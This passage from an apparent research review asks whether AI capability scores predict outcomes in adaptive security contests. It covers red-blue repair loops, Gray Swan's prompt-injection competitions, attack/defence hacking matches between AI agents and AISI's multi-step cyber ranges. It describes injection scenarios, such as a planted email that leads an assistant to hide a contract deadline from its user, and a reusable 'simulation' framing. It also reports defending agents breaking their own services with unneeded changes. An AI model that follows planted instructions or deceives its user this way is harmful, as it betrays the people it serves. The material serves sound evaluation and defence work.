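The defender's success rate reached 80% by the third round and 90% by the fifth. A repair counted as a success only if the application still worked. None of the repairs in the red-blue loop disrupted the service, but up to 60% did when Liu and colleagues used agents that cooperated instead of competing.

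The defender's opponent told it exactly what was wrong, which a real attacker wouldn't do. This exercise is closer to a company hiring security testers and fixing what they find. It gives some reason to expect that defenders can improve quickly with good information, but it doesn't help much in predicting what happens when the attacker hides its methods.

The results also can't show whether benchmark scores predict the winner. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.2, Qwen3-max, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. Their report gives scores for three of these on PACEbench, a hacking benchmark: 0.280 for GPT-5.2, 0.190 for Qwen3-max and 0.161 for Gemini 3 Pro. But it doesn't give separate results from the loop for each model. The attacker and defender also ran on the same model, so there was never a capability gap between them. To test whether scores predict the winner, a study would need to pair different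 models and report the result of each pairing.

The report also gives conflicting PACEbench results. Its text states that no model got past the firewalls, but its results table shows three models, including GPT-5.2, succeeding on a third of the firewall tasks. Removing those tasks would lower GPT-5.2's score to about 0.213 and leave the order of these three models unchanged.

*ACEA*, the attack-and-defence platform where the choice of target mattered most, also lets both sides adapt. After each round, the platform can give each side a hint based on earlier results, such as a strategy to try next. Participants can ignore the hints. Hints were on throughout the main comparison of defences, so its results can't show whether they helped either side.

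The platform does record whether the defence blocked an attack or the target refused without help, which solves one problem in deciding who won. In one run of 30 rounds, a minimal defence had a perfect record although it blocked nothing, because the target refused every attack. A buyer who saw only the success rate could pay for a defence that did nothing, and would find out only after using it with a more vulnerable model.

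The ACEA experiments don't include capability scores for the targets either. The experiments' developers hadn't recorded which models they used and had to work it out from server logs. Ministral 3B, the smallest of the four targets, was the most vulnerable, which fits the general finding that weaker models are easier to break. With the weakest defence, attacks on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded between 0% and 13% of the time, and these rates are too close to rank the three models reliably.

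## Public red-teaming competitions against frontier models

In a public red-teaming competition, people can win prizes for making AI agents break set rules. Participants can revise an attack after each reply and reuse a trick that worked on one model against the others. The models stay fixed throughout, so only the attackers adapt. But developers can respond between rounds, because the organisers give them some of the successful attacks.

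The security company Gray Swan has run the best-known public red-teaming competitions. A model's capability score was a poor guide to how well it resisted attacks there, although Panfilov's team had found a close relationship between the two when language models attacked one another.

### The 2025 competition

Gray Swan ran the first of two large competitions in March and April 2025, with AISI and several AI developers as sponsors. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that almost 2,000 people attempted about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models for prizes worth $171,800. In one of the 44 scenarios, the agent acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker had to obtain someone else's record.

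About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly in every kind of scenario it faced. Success rates for individual models ranged from 1.5% to 6.7%, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Anthropic's models were the hardest to break, including the small and already old Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Zou and colleagues then replayed successful attacks against other models. Attacks that worked on a resistant model usually worked on less resistant ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. They built a benchmark of 4,700 prompts from these attacks and ran it on 19 models. With one query per scenario, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten queries, they succeeded in close to 100% of scenarios for most models, so the benchmark no longer separated those models.

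The capability score in this study was accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable to replayed attacks, but there were many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities, but attacks succeeded against them at very different rates. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and did better on benchmarks, but it was not correspondingly harder to break. Release date made little or no difference. Extra computing power for reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly less vulnerable and hardly helped o3-mini.

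This comparison used saved attacks, so strictly speaking it relates one fixed test to another. It is still relevant to adaptive contests because people developed the attacks by watching how models responded.

### The 2026 competition on hidden instructions

The second competition, which Gray Swan published in March 2026, tested only indirect prompt injection, in which the attack reaches an agent through material it reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an assistant checks a user's inbox for urgent messages. The attacker controls part of a marketing email and tries to make the assistant mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In nearly all scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action, and in most the agent also had to keep the user from noticing.

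The competition attracted 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. There were 41 scenarios, though the reported success rates leave out four from a trial wave. The organisers hid the models' names, so participants could not deliberately go after a particular developer. Dziemian and colleagues give these ASRs in their text:

| Model | ASR per attempt |
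|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |

The other eight models fell between the two extremes, with OpenAI's GPT-5 models towards the resistant end. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 counted scenarios, and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

These rates are low partly because they count every exploratory message from participants of all abilities. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. Stronger attacks succeed much more often. On another Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. But the competition also gave attackers advantages that they would often lack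 in practice, such as seeing the agent's conversation and knowing the exact action to trigger.

Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 (p = 0.30) between models' attack success rate (ASR) and their scores on GPQA Diamond. More capable models were slightly harder to break on average, but GPQA Diamond scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in ASR. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models of its time but was the easiest to break. Kimi K2 had about the same GPQA Diamond score, around 85%, but little more than half the ASR.

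Gemini's ranking depended partly on the mix of scenarios. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through screenshots and 8.9% of the time when it called software tools. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the whole competition, 45% worked against Gemini, 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, reached the same conclusion about capability. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded and that this "did not correlate uniformly with model capability". However, CAISI helped design the analysis and used the same competition data, so its account is not independent confirmation.

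### What 13 models can show

With 13 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The calculation is:

1. Testing a correlation r over n models uses t = r√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²), with n − 2 degrees of freedom.
2. For 11 degrees of freedom, the two-sided 5% threshold for t is 2.20.
3. Solving for r gives 2.20/√(11 + 2.20²), or 0.55.

The 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −0.31 runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the result is compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong negative one. If the true correlation were −0.5, a study of this size would fail to detect it more than half the time. Detecting a true correlation of −0.31 four times out of five would take about 80 models. Later benchmarks are not much bigger. *INFUSE* (2026), which also tests indirect prompt injection, covers 19 models, and this lowers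 the threshold for statistical significance only to about 0.46.

But the competition does provide evidence against a correlation as strong as Panfilov's, which is about −0.91 and lies well outside the competition's interval. If Panfilov's figure used all 25 targets left after the exclusions, its own interval is about −0.96 to −0.80, which does not overlap the competition's. Both intervals are too narrow because they treat the models as independent, while models from one developer share data and training methods. Even so, luck alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

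Errors in the capability score could explain some of it. Most models competed with extended reasoning switched off, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept it on. The GPQA scores came from published results. If developers or testers obtained them with reasoning on, the scores measure somewhat different systems from the ones people attacked.

### Resistance as a scale of its own

The replayed attacks ranked the models much more clearly than the capability scores did. The 44 saved attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time against every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. Jain and colleagues had seen the same asymmetry between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

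This pattern suggests that one number per model could describe resistance to these attacks fairly well, as a rating does for players in a game with few rock-paper-scissors cycles. The exam score isn't a good estimate of that number. A buyer would learn more from how a model fared against attacks developed against other models, since the results of replaying those attacks broadly matched the competition's ranking.

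Still, the order isn't perfectly stable, since Gemini moved up past at least two models in the replays. The weakest setting also differed between models. Across all models, attacks succeeded more often when the agent called tools (4.8%) than when it operated a computer (3.1%), but the reverse was true for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5.

### Results for newer models

Gray Swan planned to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and models (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). In another of its challenges, participants attacked eight anonymous models and could see the models' reasoning and the judges' criteria. Gray Swan counted 4,389 successes in 64,844 submissions, or about 7%. An attack had to work in several test cases to count, so this rate can't be compared directly with the 3.2% from 2026.

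By July 2026 the differences between developers had, if anything, grown. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces results on an indirect-injection benchmark, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes to Gray Swan. The ASRs within 15 attempts were:

| Model | ASR@15 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
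| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models, was harder to break than Terra and Luna but barely harder to break than its predecessor. It was ten times as vulnerable as Opus 5. Two leading models released in the same year are unlikely to differ that much in general ability. The figures come from Anthropic's documentation, and Anthropic had received attacks on its models from Gray Swan, so training on similar attacks may account for some of Claude's lead. Such training would make Claude more robust to those methods, but it is less certain to help against others.

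Willison (2026) reports that in a smaller public contest in 2026, about 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it leak a secret, and here too the defender did well, as nobody succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%. But the contest involved only one secret, protected by specific written rules, and nobody tested a less capable model under the same conditions.

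### Why attacks by models gave a stronger correlation

Range restriction could explain some of the difference, because frontier models have similar scores, but it would have to be extreme to explain all of it. If resistance depended on capability exactly as it did in Panfilov's data, with the same scatter around the trend, the 13 models' scores would have to be packed about seven times as tightly as those in Panfilov's data to weaken the correlation from −0.91 to −0.31. The range can't have been that narrow, because the competition included both Claude Opus 4.5 and SecAlign 70B, a retrained Llama 3.3 70B.

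Panfilov's formula, which has a slope of 1.73, offers another check. If capability alone explained the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro's ASR of 8.5% and Opus 4.5's 0.5%, their scores would be 1.7 apart in log-odds. With Gemini at 85%, Opus would have needed about 97%, and no rival led Gemini by that much at the time. This is only a rough guide because the formula was fitted to a different exam and to success within 25 attempts.

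Differences in safety training fit the results better. In the 2026 competition, a model's developer predicted how hard it was to break better than its exam score did. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were harder to break, but this is weak evidence on its own because three models would fall in that order by chance one time in six. The two studies conflict partly because they handled outliers differently. Panfilov's team left the unusually resistant Llama models out of its calculation, while Dziemian and colleagues kept Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was unusually vulnerable for its score.

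The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides a more direct test. While developing Beam, an open-weight model, the company Reflection gave the same safety training to a model with 100 billion parameters and to one with 501 billion. The larger model refused about half as many permissible requests but was also about 3% worse at refusing harmful ones, so more capacity did not produce more resistance in this case. This is a single comparison on an early version of Reflection's own test, which measures refusals of harmful requests, not prompt injection.

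Whether the attackers are human seems to matter less than one might expect. In Panfilov's formula, a stronger attacker raises the ASR against every target without changing their order, so the attackers' skill alone couldn't remove the correlation. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) tested an automated attacker, PIMiner, against nine models on the 2026 scenarios and found that their order broadly matched the human results. Opus 4.5 was again the hardest to break, with an ASR of 4.8% within ten attempts, compared with 81.0% for GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI's trained attacker in *GPT-Red* did better than the human participants on the same dataset, so the humans were not simply too strong for a capable model to resist.

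Members of a crowd, unlike a single attacker, can share what works. In the 2026 competition, one template that presented the conversation as a simulation worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models with minimal changes. Successful attacks on several models began to accumulate faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective method and were reusing it. Such discoveries could change the ranking of models with similar resistance. No study has yet compared a crowd with isolated attackers on the same models, so the size of this effect is unknown.

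### Is indirect injection different?

Panfilov's attackers asked for harmful content directly, while the 2026 participants hid instructions in other material. A model could be good at recognising harmful requests and bad at telling a user's instructions from a stranger's. Success rates certainly depend on the method. In the 2025 competition, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. (Both exceed the overall 3.4%, so they must use a different count of attempts, and only the comparison between them is useful.)

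In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the security vendor Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) also found that the same models ranked differently against single-message attacks than against attacks spread over a conversation.

Reflection's report makes it possible to compare a direct and an indirect test on some of the same models. In the direct test, a language model played a malicious user who adapted to the agent's replies over as many as 15 turns. In the indirect test, based on AgentDojo, the agent met instructions planted in its tools' output. Terminal-Bench, which measures how well a model completes tasks on a command line, can serve as the capability score:

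| Model | Terminal-Bench | ASR of the adaptive user | ASR of planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.6% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 88.2% | 9.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 86.6% | 12.8% | 0.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81.0% | 21.0% | – |
| Beam | 80.1% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| Inkling | 63.8% | 37.0% | 43.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 56.4% | 44.1% | 1.2% |

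The rank correlation between capability and resistance is 0.98 for the adaptive user and 0.88 for the planted instructions. The first result agrees with Panfilov's, but uses newer models and a different capability score. The second shows that resistance can still rise with capability under indirect injection. But both correlations come from only seven or eight models with a wide range of scores, and Nemotron 3 Ultra's low ASR in the last column may reflect weakness, since it completed only 61% of the ordinary tasks without any attack.

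The planted instructions also appear to have been fixed in advance, so an adaptive attacker might succeed far more often. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another model in Reflection's indirect test, had an attack success rate of 0.9%. PIMiner broke the same model in 93.3% of AgentDojo cases within ten attempts, the highest rate among its nine targets on that benchmark. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because the harnesses differed, but that difference is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

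The available data therefore count against chance, range restriction or human attackers as the main reason for the conflict. They can't separate the effects of safety training from those of the kind of attack, because a developer may train its models well against one kind and neglect the other. To separate them, researchers would need to test the same large group of models against direct and indirect attacks, from both people and automated attackers, and include versions of each model that differ only in safety training.

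## Attack/defence hacking contests between AI agents

In an attack/defence CTF, each team repairs its own copy of the same vulnerable machine and attacks the opponent's copy. Both sides can therefore adapt during the match, unlike the models in Gray Swan's competitions, which could not change their defences while people attacked them.

### What earns points

The rules in Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, show how the scoring works. Each machine holds two flags. The user flag is in an ordinary user's folder, and the root flag is in a folder that only the administrator can open. A match lasts 20 minutes, and a program checks every service once a minute:

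| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Capturing the opponent's user flag | +100 |
| Capturing the opponent's root flag | +200 |
| Own service passes all checks | +13 per check |
| Own service is down or partly broken | −5 per check |
| Own flag is missing or altered | −10 |

A service that passes all 20 checks earns 260 points, while one that is down throughout loses 100. This 360-point difference exceeds the 300 points available for capturing both flags on a machine. Six minutes of downtime leaves a team 108 points worse off, slightly more than its opponent would gain by capturing a user flag, so a careless repair that takes a service down can affect the score more than an intrusion.

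Most hacking benchmarks, including Cybench, test only attack. A Cybench score can predict who wins an attack/defence contest only if good attackers also tend to be good at repairing a service without breaking it.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the first hacking tournament between machines in August 2016. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) recounts how seven automated systems attacked one another's programs and repaired their own without human help. DARPA had commissioned the programs for the event, so none of the systems had analysed them before. The systems relied on methods such as fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until one makes it crash) and did not use language models.

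DARPA scored the systems on protecting their machines, finding vulnerabilities and keeping the software working. A repair that blocked an attack but broke the program could lower a team's score. According to techyes' *Carnegie Mellon team wins AI security battle royale*, keeping the systems running was one of the hardest parts of the contest. The winner, Mayhem, pulled ahead in the tenth of 95 rounds but scored zero in several later rounds because of system failures. A test that only counted the flaws Mayhem could find would have missed this unreliability, and Mayhem could have lost the contest because of it if its lead had been smaller.

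Mayhem then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and finished last. Its record against six other machines had ranked it correctly among machines but did little to predict how it would do against people.

DARPA's later contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, required systems to find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025). In the 2025 final, they found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and repaired 43, according to Shapira. This is good evidence that automated systems can repair real code, but unlike in DARPA's earlier contest, nobody was attacking the software during the repairs.

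### The same model on both sides

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 attack/defence matches of 15 minutes each between AI teams on the training platform Hack The Box. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, both using Claude Sonnet 4 in a harness called CAI. The defending agent had full control of its team's machine, while the attacking agent started with only the opponent's network address. Teams could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags and up to 200 for keeping their own services available.

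Twelve matches ended in draws, and in nine of these neither team captured a flag or lost any availability points. Availability decided ten of the 11 other matches, and captured flags decided one. Balassone and colleagues attribute three of the 11 to captured flags, but in two of those three, both teams captured a user flag and the team with better availability won.

In the match decided by flags, the winning attacker found a password in a file that anyone could download, logged in with it and used a badly configured program to take full control. Its team earned all 300 flag points and won 350 to 100, despite earning only 50 of the 200 availability points. In another match, a team captured a user flag but lost 100 availability points, so it only drew.

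The scoring can also hide a clear difference in security. In a match on a machine called Opera, one team broke into its opponent's machine, repaired three vulnerabilities in its own and kept the opponent out. The match still ended in a draw at 200 points each, because breaking in earns no points unless the attacker also captures a flag.

Team 2 won nine of the 11 decided matches, even though both teams used the same model and harness. Two equal teams would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time. Luck alone may explain the result, but Balassone and colleagues did not vary the order or settings to balance out differences between the teams, and people sometimes had to redirect stuck agents. Someone who didn't know the models were identical might have concluded that Team 2's was better.

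### Which side looks stronger

Balassone and colleagues wanted to know whether AI is better at attack or defence. The answer depends on what counts as success. Each of the 23 matches had two teams, which gives 46 attempts at each role:

| Definition of success | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The attacker breaks in | 28.3% |
| The attacker captures the user flag | 13.0% |
| The attacker captures the root flag | 2.2% |
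| The defender repairs at least one vulnerability | 54.3% |
| The defender does so and keeps full availability | 23.9% |
| The defender does so, keeps full availability and nobody breaks in | 15.2% |

When one repair counts as success, defenders succeed more often than attackers, at 54.3% against 28.3% (p = 0.019). When defenders must also keep the service fully available, the difference is no longer statistically significant. Under the strictest definition, the defenders' rate falls to 15.2%, which is below the attackers' rate but not significantly so.

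Much of the drop comes from failed repairs or unnecessary changes. Defending agents often lost availability points by altering settings unrelated to any vulnerability, such as those for remote login. Teams kept full availability in 11 of 25 cases when they repaired at least one vulnerability and in 14 of 21 when they repaired none. These samples are small, but doing nothing seems to have been a fairly good way to avoid losing availability points.

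The strictest definition is stricter than most companies would need, because it counts a defence as a failure if the defender repaired nothing, even when the service ran perfectly and nobody broke in. In the match results, 18 of 46 machines (39%) had full availability and no intrusion, and 11 of those had no repairs. Counting all 18 as successes again puts defence ahead of the 28.3% break-in rate. But much of that result is due to weak attackers, and a better attacker might have broken into the same machines.

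Repairs also did not visibly keep attackers out. Attackers broke into eight of the 25 machines whose defenders had repaired something and five of the other 21. Repairs may still have helped. A defender might have repaired a vulnerability too late, or repaired one while the attacker used another. Some machines probably also had weaknesses that were easy to find, which would help both attacker and defender.

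Finding vulnerabilities may be the main difficulty for both sides. Shapira cites BountyBench, a test based on real software vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. With up to three attempts, the best system found 12.5% of them. The best results were 67.5% for exploiting a known vulnerability and 90% for repairing one. If finding vulnerabilities limits both attack and defence, a score for that ability could predict a good deal about performance in both roles. But it would not measure how often a defender breaks its own service, and availability decided ten of the 11 matches that had a winner.

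The results are evidence against the claim that AI always favours the attacker, but they come from contests whose conditions helped the defender. Each team had one machine to protect and could inspect it from the inside. The attacker had 15 minutes, whereas a real intruder can take weeks. Balassone and colleagues calculate that if every break-in without a flag had led to a user flag, 15 matches would have been decided instead of 11, and attacks would have won nine matches instead of three. A longer time limit could therefore have changed both who won and the apparent balance between attack and defence.

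### Cybench scores compared with match results

Because Balassone's teams used the same model, their matches can't show whether the model with the higher score wins. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report both scores on fixed tests and results from matches between different models, which allows a direct comparison. They work for Alias Robotics, which makes the CAI harness and a security model called alias1, so the company had a commercial interest in the outcome. It also built all ten machines used in the matches, which gave it a great deal of control over the conditions.

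In the main comparison, alias1 played GPT-5 on all ten machines. Both models used CAI, with one attacking and one defending agent per machine. Their results were:

| Test | alias1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base (easier hacking puzzles) | 67% | 58% |
| Cybench | 31% | 28% |
| CyberMetric (security knowledge) | 89% | 87% |
| Cyber ranges | 50% | 60% |
| Machines won in direct matches | 2 | 4 |

The other four machines ended in ties, so GPT-5 won more often despite scoring lower on Cybench, Base and CyberMetric. It scored higher only on the cyber ranges, which test longer attacks on simulated networks. The harness came from alias1's developer, so it is unlikely to explain GPT-5's advantage.

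But four wins to two is very weak evidence that GPT-5 was the better contestant. If the two were equally likely to win each decided machine, the calculation would be:

1. Six decided machines can fall in 2⁶ = 64 equally likely ways.
2. GPT-5 wins at least four in 15 + 6 + 1 = 22 of them.
3. alias1 wins at least four in another 22.
4. A split of 4–2 or wider therefore has a probability of 44/64, or about 0.69.

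Even a 5–1 result would have had a p-value of 0.22, and only 6–0 would have been significant at the 5% level. If GPT-5's true win rate on decided machines were two-thirds, a study would need about 70 decided machines to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 115 machines in total at the same rate of ties.

The Cybench scores did not support a strong prediction either. The three-point gap between the models amounts to about one puzzle, or only 0.14 in log-odds. If that gap carried over in full to the log-odds of winning a decided machine, alias1 would have a 54% chance of winning each one and would be expected to win about 3.2 of the six. It won two, which is consistent with Cybench scores being perfectly calibrated or having no predictive value.

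A second match gave alias1 three wins, five ties and two losses against Claude Sonnet 4. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues don't report a Cybench score for that model, so this match can't test whether the benchmark predicts the winner. Across the two matches, nine of the 20 machines ended in ties, which gave no information about which model was better. The match timelines show few captured flags and frequent service failures. As in Balassone's experiment, the models seem to have been better at disrupting their own services than at breaking into their opponent's.

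### When the harness changes as well

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also compared complete agents, each with its own model and harness. CAI with alias1 played four rivals in separate 20-minute matches, using only two machines. The rivals' shares of the points, beside Cybench scores for the same or closely related models, were:

| Rival agent | Cybench score | Share of points against CAI |
|---|---|---|
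| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 42.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5-Codex | 28% (GPT-5) | 42.6% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18% | 22.9% |
| Qwen Code with Qwen3 | 10% (Qwen3-32B) | 13.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest Cybench score of any model in the study, 15 points above alias1, yet its agent, Claude Code, scored lower than CAI in their direct match. That gap is larger than the one between alias1 and GPT-5, so the result is more surprising. However, the two sides differed in both model and harness, and the match covered only two machines. CAI may have been better organised for running an attacker and a defender at the same time, since Alias Robotics built it for security work, while Claude Code was designed for programming.

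The choice of machines could also have helped CAI. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues rate both machines, Cowsay and Pingpong, as very easy. They are also the only two machines on which alias1 beat GPT-5 in the earlier match. On the other eight, it had no wins and four losses. The paper calls the pair representative, but a comparison on harder machines might have ended differently.

The benchmark did better among the four rivals. Those with higher Cybench scores always earned at least as large a share of the points as those with lower scores, although the first two tied. With only four agents, agreement this close would occur by chance about one time in 12. The scores seem to separate strong models from weak ones, as in other comparisons with a wide range of ability, but they can't identify the best complete agent.

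Sanz-Gómez and colleagues' claim that CAI scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best agent exaggerates its lead. CAI's total of 751 combines its best results from four matches, while each rival had only one match. In the direct match with Claude Code, CAI won with 57.4% of the points, about 1.3 times as many as its opponent.

### Contests since 2025

Hack The Box closed the service used for Balassone's matches in June 2025, so nobody can repeat the experiment there with newer models. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) argue in a later *Cybersecurity AI* paper that well-designed AI agents have made jeopardy contests too easy, and that organisers should replace them with attack/defence ones. But most of the published evidence on attack/defence matches between language models still comes from their own company, Alias Robotics. In August 2026, Shapira described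 open tournaments between AI teams as a format for the future.

Alias Robotics has studied how much changing the harness can affect an agent's performance when the model stays the same. *Cybersecurity AI: A Game-Theoretic AI for Guiding Attack and Defense* (2026) tests a system that reads an agent's logs, maps possible routes of attack, calculates which ones each side should concentrate on, and adds advice to the agent's instructions. On a practice machine with no opponent, the model alias1 succeeded in 2 of 15 attempts without the advice and in 6 of 14 when a language model wrote the advice. The difference is large but could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11, Fisher's exact test).

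The experiment then moved to attack/defence matches, again on Cowsay and Pingpong. Teams with different kinds of guidance played an unguided team, and every agent used alias1. Because both sides have the same capability score, this design can isolate the effect of the guidance but can't test whether scores predict winners.

Jain and colleagues report a much larger competition between harnesses, held in April 2026. It had the same limitation, because all the harnesses used the same model. Its battles also involved manipulating AI assistants rather than breaking into computers.

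Human competitions have also begun to admit AI teams. *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (qweary, 2026), an account by the swarm's operator, reports that a defending team of 30 to 40 Claude agents faced attackers with their own AI swarm at a regional contest in March 2026. A single event with people on both sides can't provide the repeated matches needed to test a forecast.

A better study would have several current models play one another in the same harness, on the same machines, with enough matches that don't end in a draw to separate skill from luck. It would also report break-ins, repairs and outages separately for each pairing. Newer models should draw less often, since they are much better attackers than Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5. Hacking scores are less useful for predicting how often models will break their own services while making repairs.

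Researchers would also need a different benchmark, because Cybench can no longer rank the leading models. NYU CTF Bench, a set of 200 puzzles from student competitions, still separates some recent models. Shapira cites results from April 2026 that range from 13.5% solved for GPT-5.2 to 59% for Claude Opus 4.5. The toolset also affected scores. Gemini 3 Pro solved 52% with a version of Linux made for security testing and 42.5% with an ordinary one.

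Old puzzles may also be poor predictors because their solutions may already be public. CTFusion, a study Shapira also describes, tested three models on NYU CTF Bench and on new puzzles from five live competitions. Average success was 14.4% on the old puzzles and 6.3% on the new ones. Web search nearly doubled one agent's score on the old puzzles, and the logs contained 63 cases of it copying a flag directly from the web. An attack/defence match on a newly built machine has no published answer to copy, so a score that partly reflects copying could overstate an agent's chances.

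## Cyber ranges with and without a live defender

The attack/defence matches between AI agents lasted 15 or 20 minutes, and each attacker faced a single machine. On a cyber range, an attacker who breaks into one machine still has to find a way to the next. Typical steps include scanning for other machines, stealing a password and using it to log in somewhere else. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines in four subnets. The attacker starts with access to the network and tries to take over all of it in 32 steps.

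Most steps depend on earlier ones, so a small difference in reliability at each step has a large effect on the chance of completing the range. If an attacker had the same probability p of succeeding at each of the 32 steps and only one try at each, it would complete the range with probability p^32. That is 27% for p = 96% and 52% for p = 98%.

Without a defender, even a long and realistic range is a static test, because the network changes only when the attacker changes it. The attacker can scan noisily, guess thousands of passwords and repeat a failed step until its budget runs out. If a live defender had a 5% chance at each step of noticing the attacker and shutting it out, an attacker that never made a mistake would complete all 32 steps only 19% of the time.

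### AISI's results without defenders

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper from AISI, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run completed 22 steps, or 69% of the total, but AISI estimated that a human expert would need only about 6 of the full attack's 14 hours to complete them. The later steps evidently take longer, so a count of steps overstates how close an attacker is to finishing.

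Each tenfold increase in the number of tokens a model could use added a similar number of completed steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, with no sign of a plateau. An operator needs more money but no extra skill to get this improvement, and a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. A range score is therefore hard to interpret without the token budget. A longer run also gives a live defender more time to notice the attack, so the gains from extra compute could be smaller when one is present.

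Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. By May 2026 a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Ten attempts each are too few to rank the newer Mythos Preview against GPT-5.5, because a difference that large would often arise by chance (p ≈ 0.37). The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The most recent models in AISI's paper had averaged fewer than two of those steps.

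The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were close to completing all 32 steps of The Last Ones. The range may therefore soon saturate, as the puzzles did.

Scores on short hacking tasks only roughly predicted progress on cyber ranges, even with no defender. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models with older closed ones. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on the ranges. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't follow a long plan.

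### The search for a defended AISI range

When AISI published its May results, it repeated its caveat about missing defenders, saying the evidence does not show "how these capabilities will translate against defended, real-world systems". It also said it was adding active defences.

In July the ranges still had no live defender. AISI's *Incident Report* mentions that AISI was comparing an existing range with a new one that month, but not whether the new one had a defender. The closest AISI came to a defended test was a two-week exercise in which it used several models to look for faults in a staging copy of its own research platform, which it describes as a defended cloud environment. The exercise was meant to find and fix misconfigurations and did not measure whether a defender could stop an intruder. AISI does not appear to have published any range result with a live defender.

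### GPT-6 Astra and "hardened" targets

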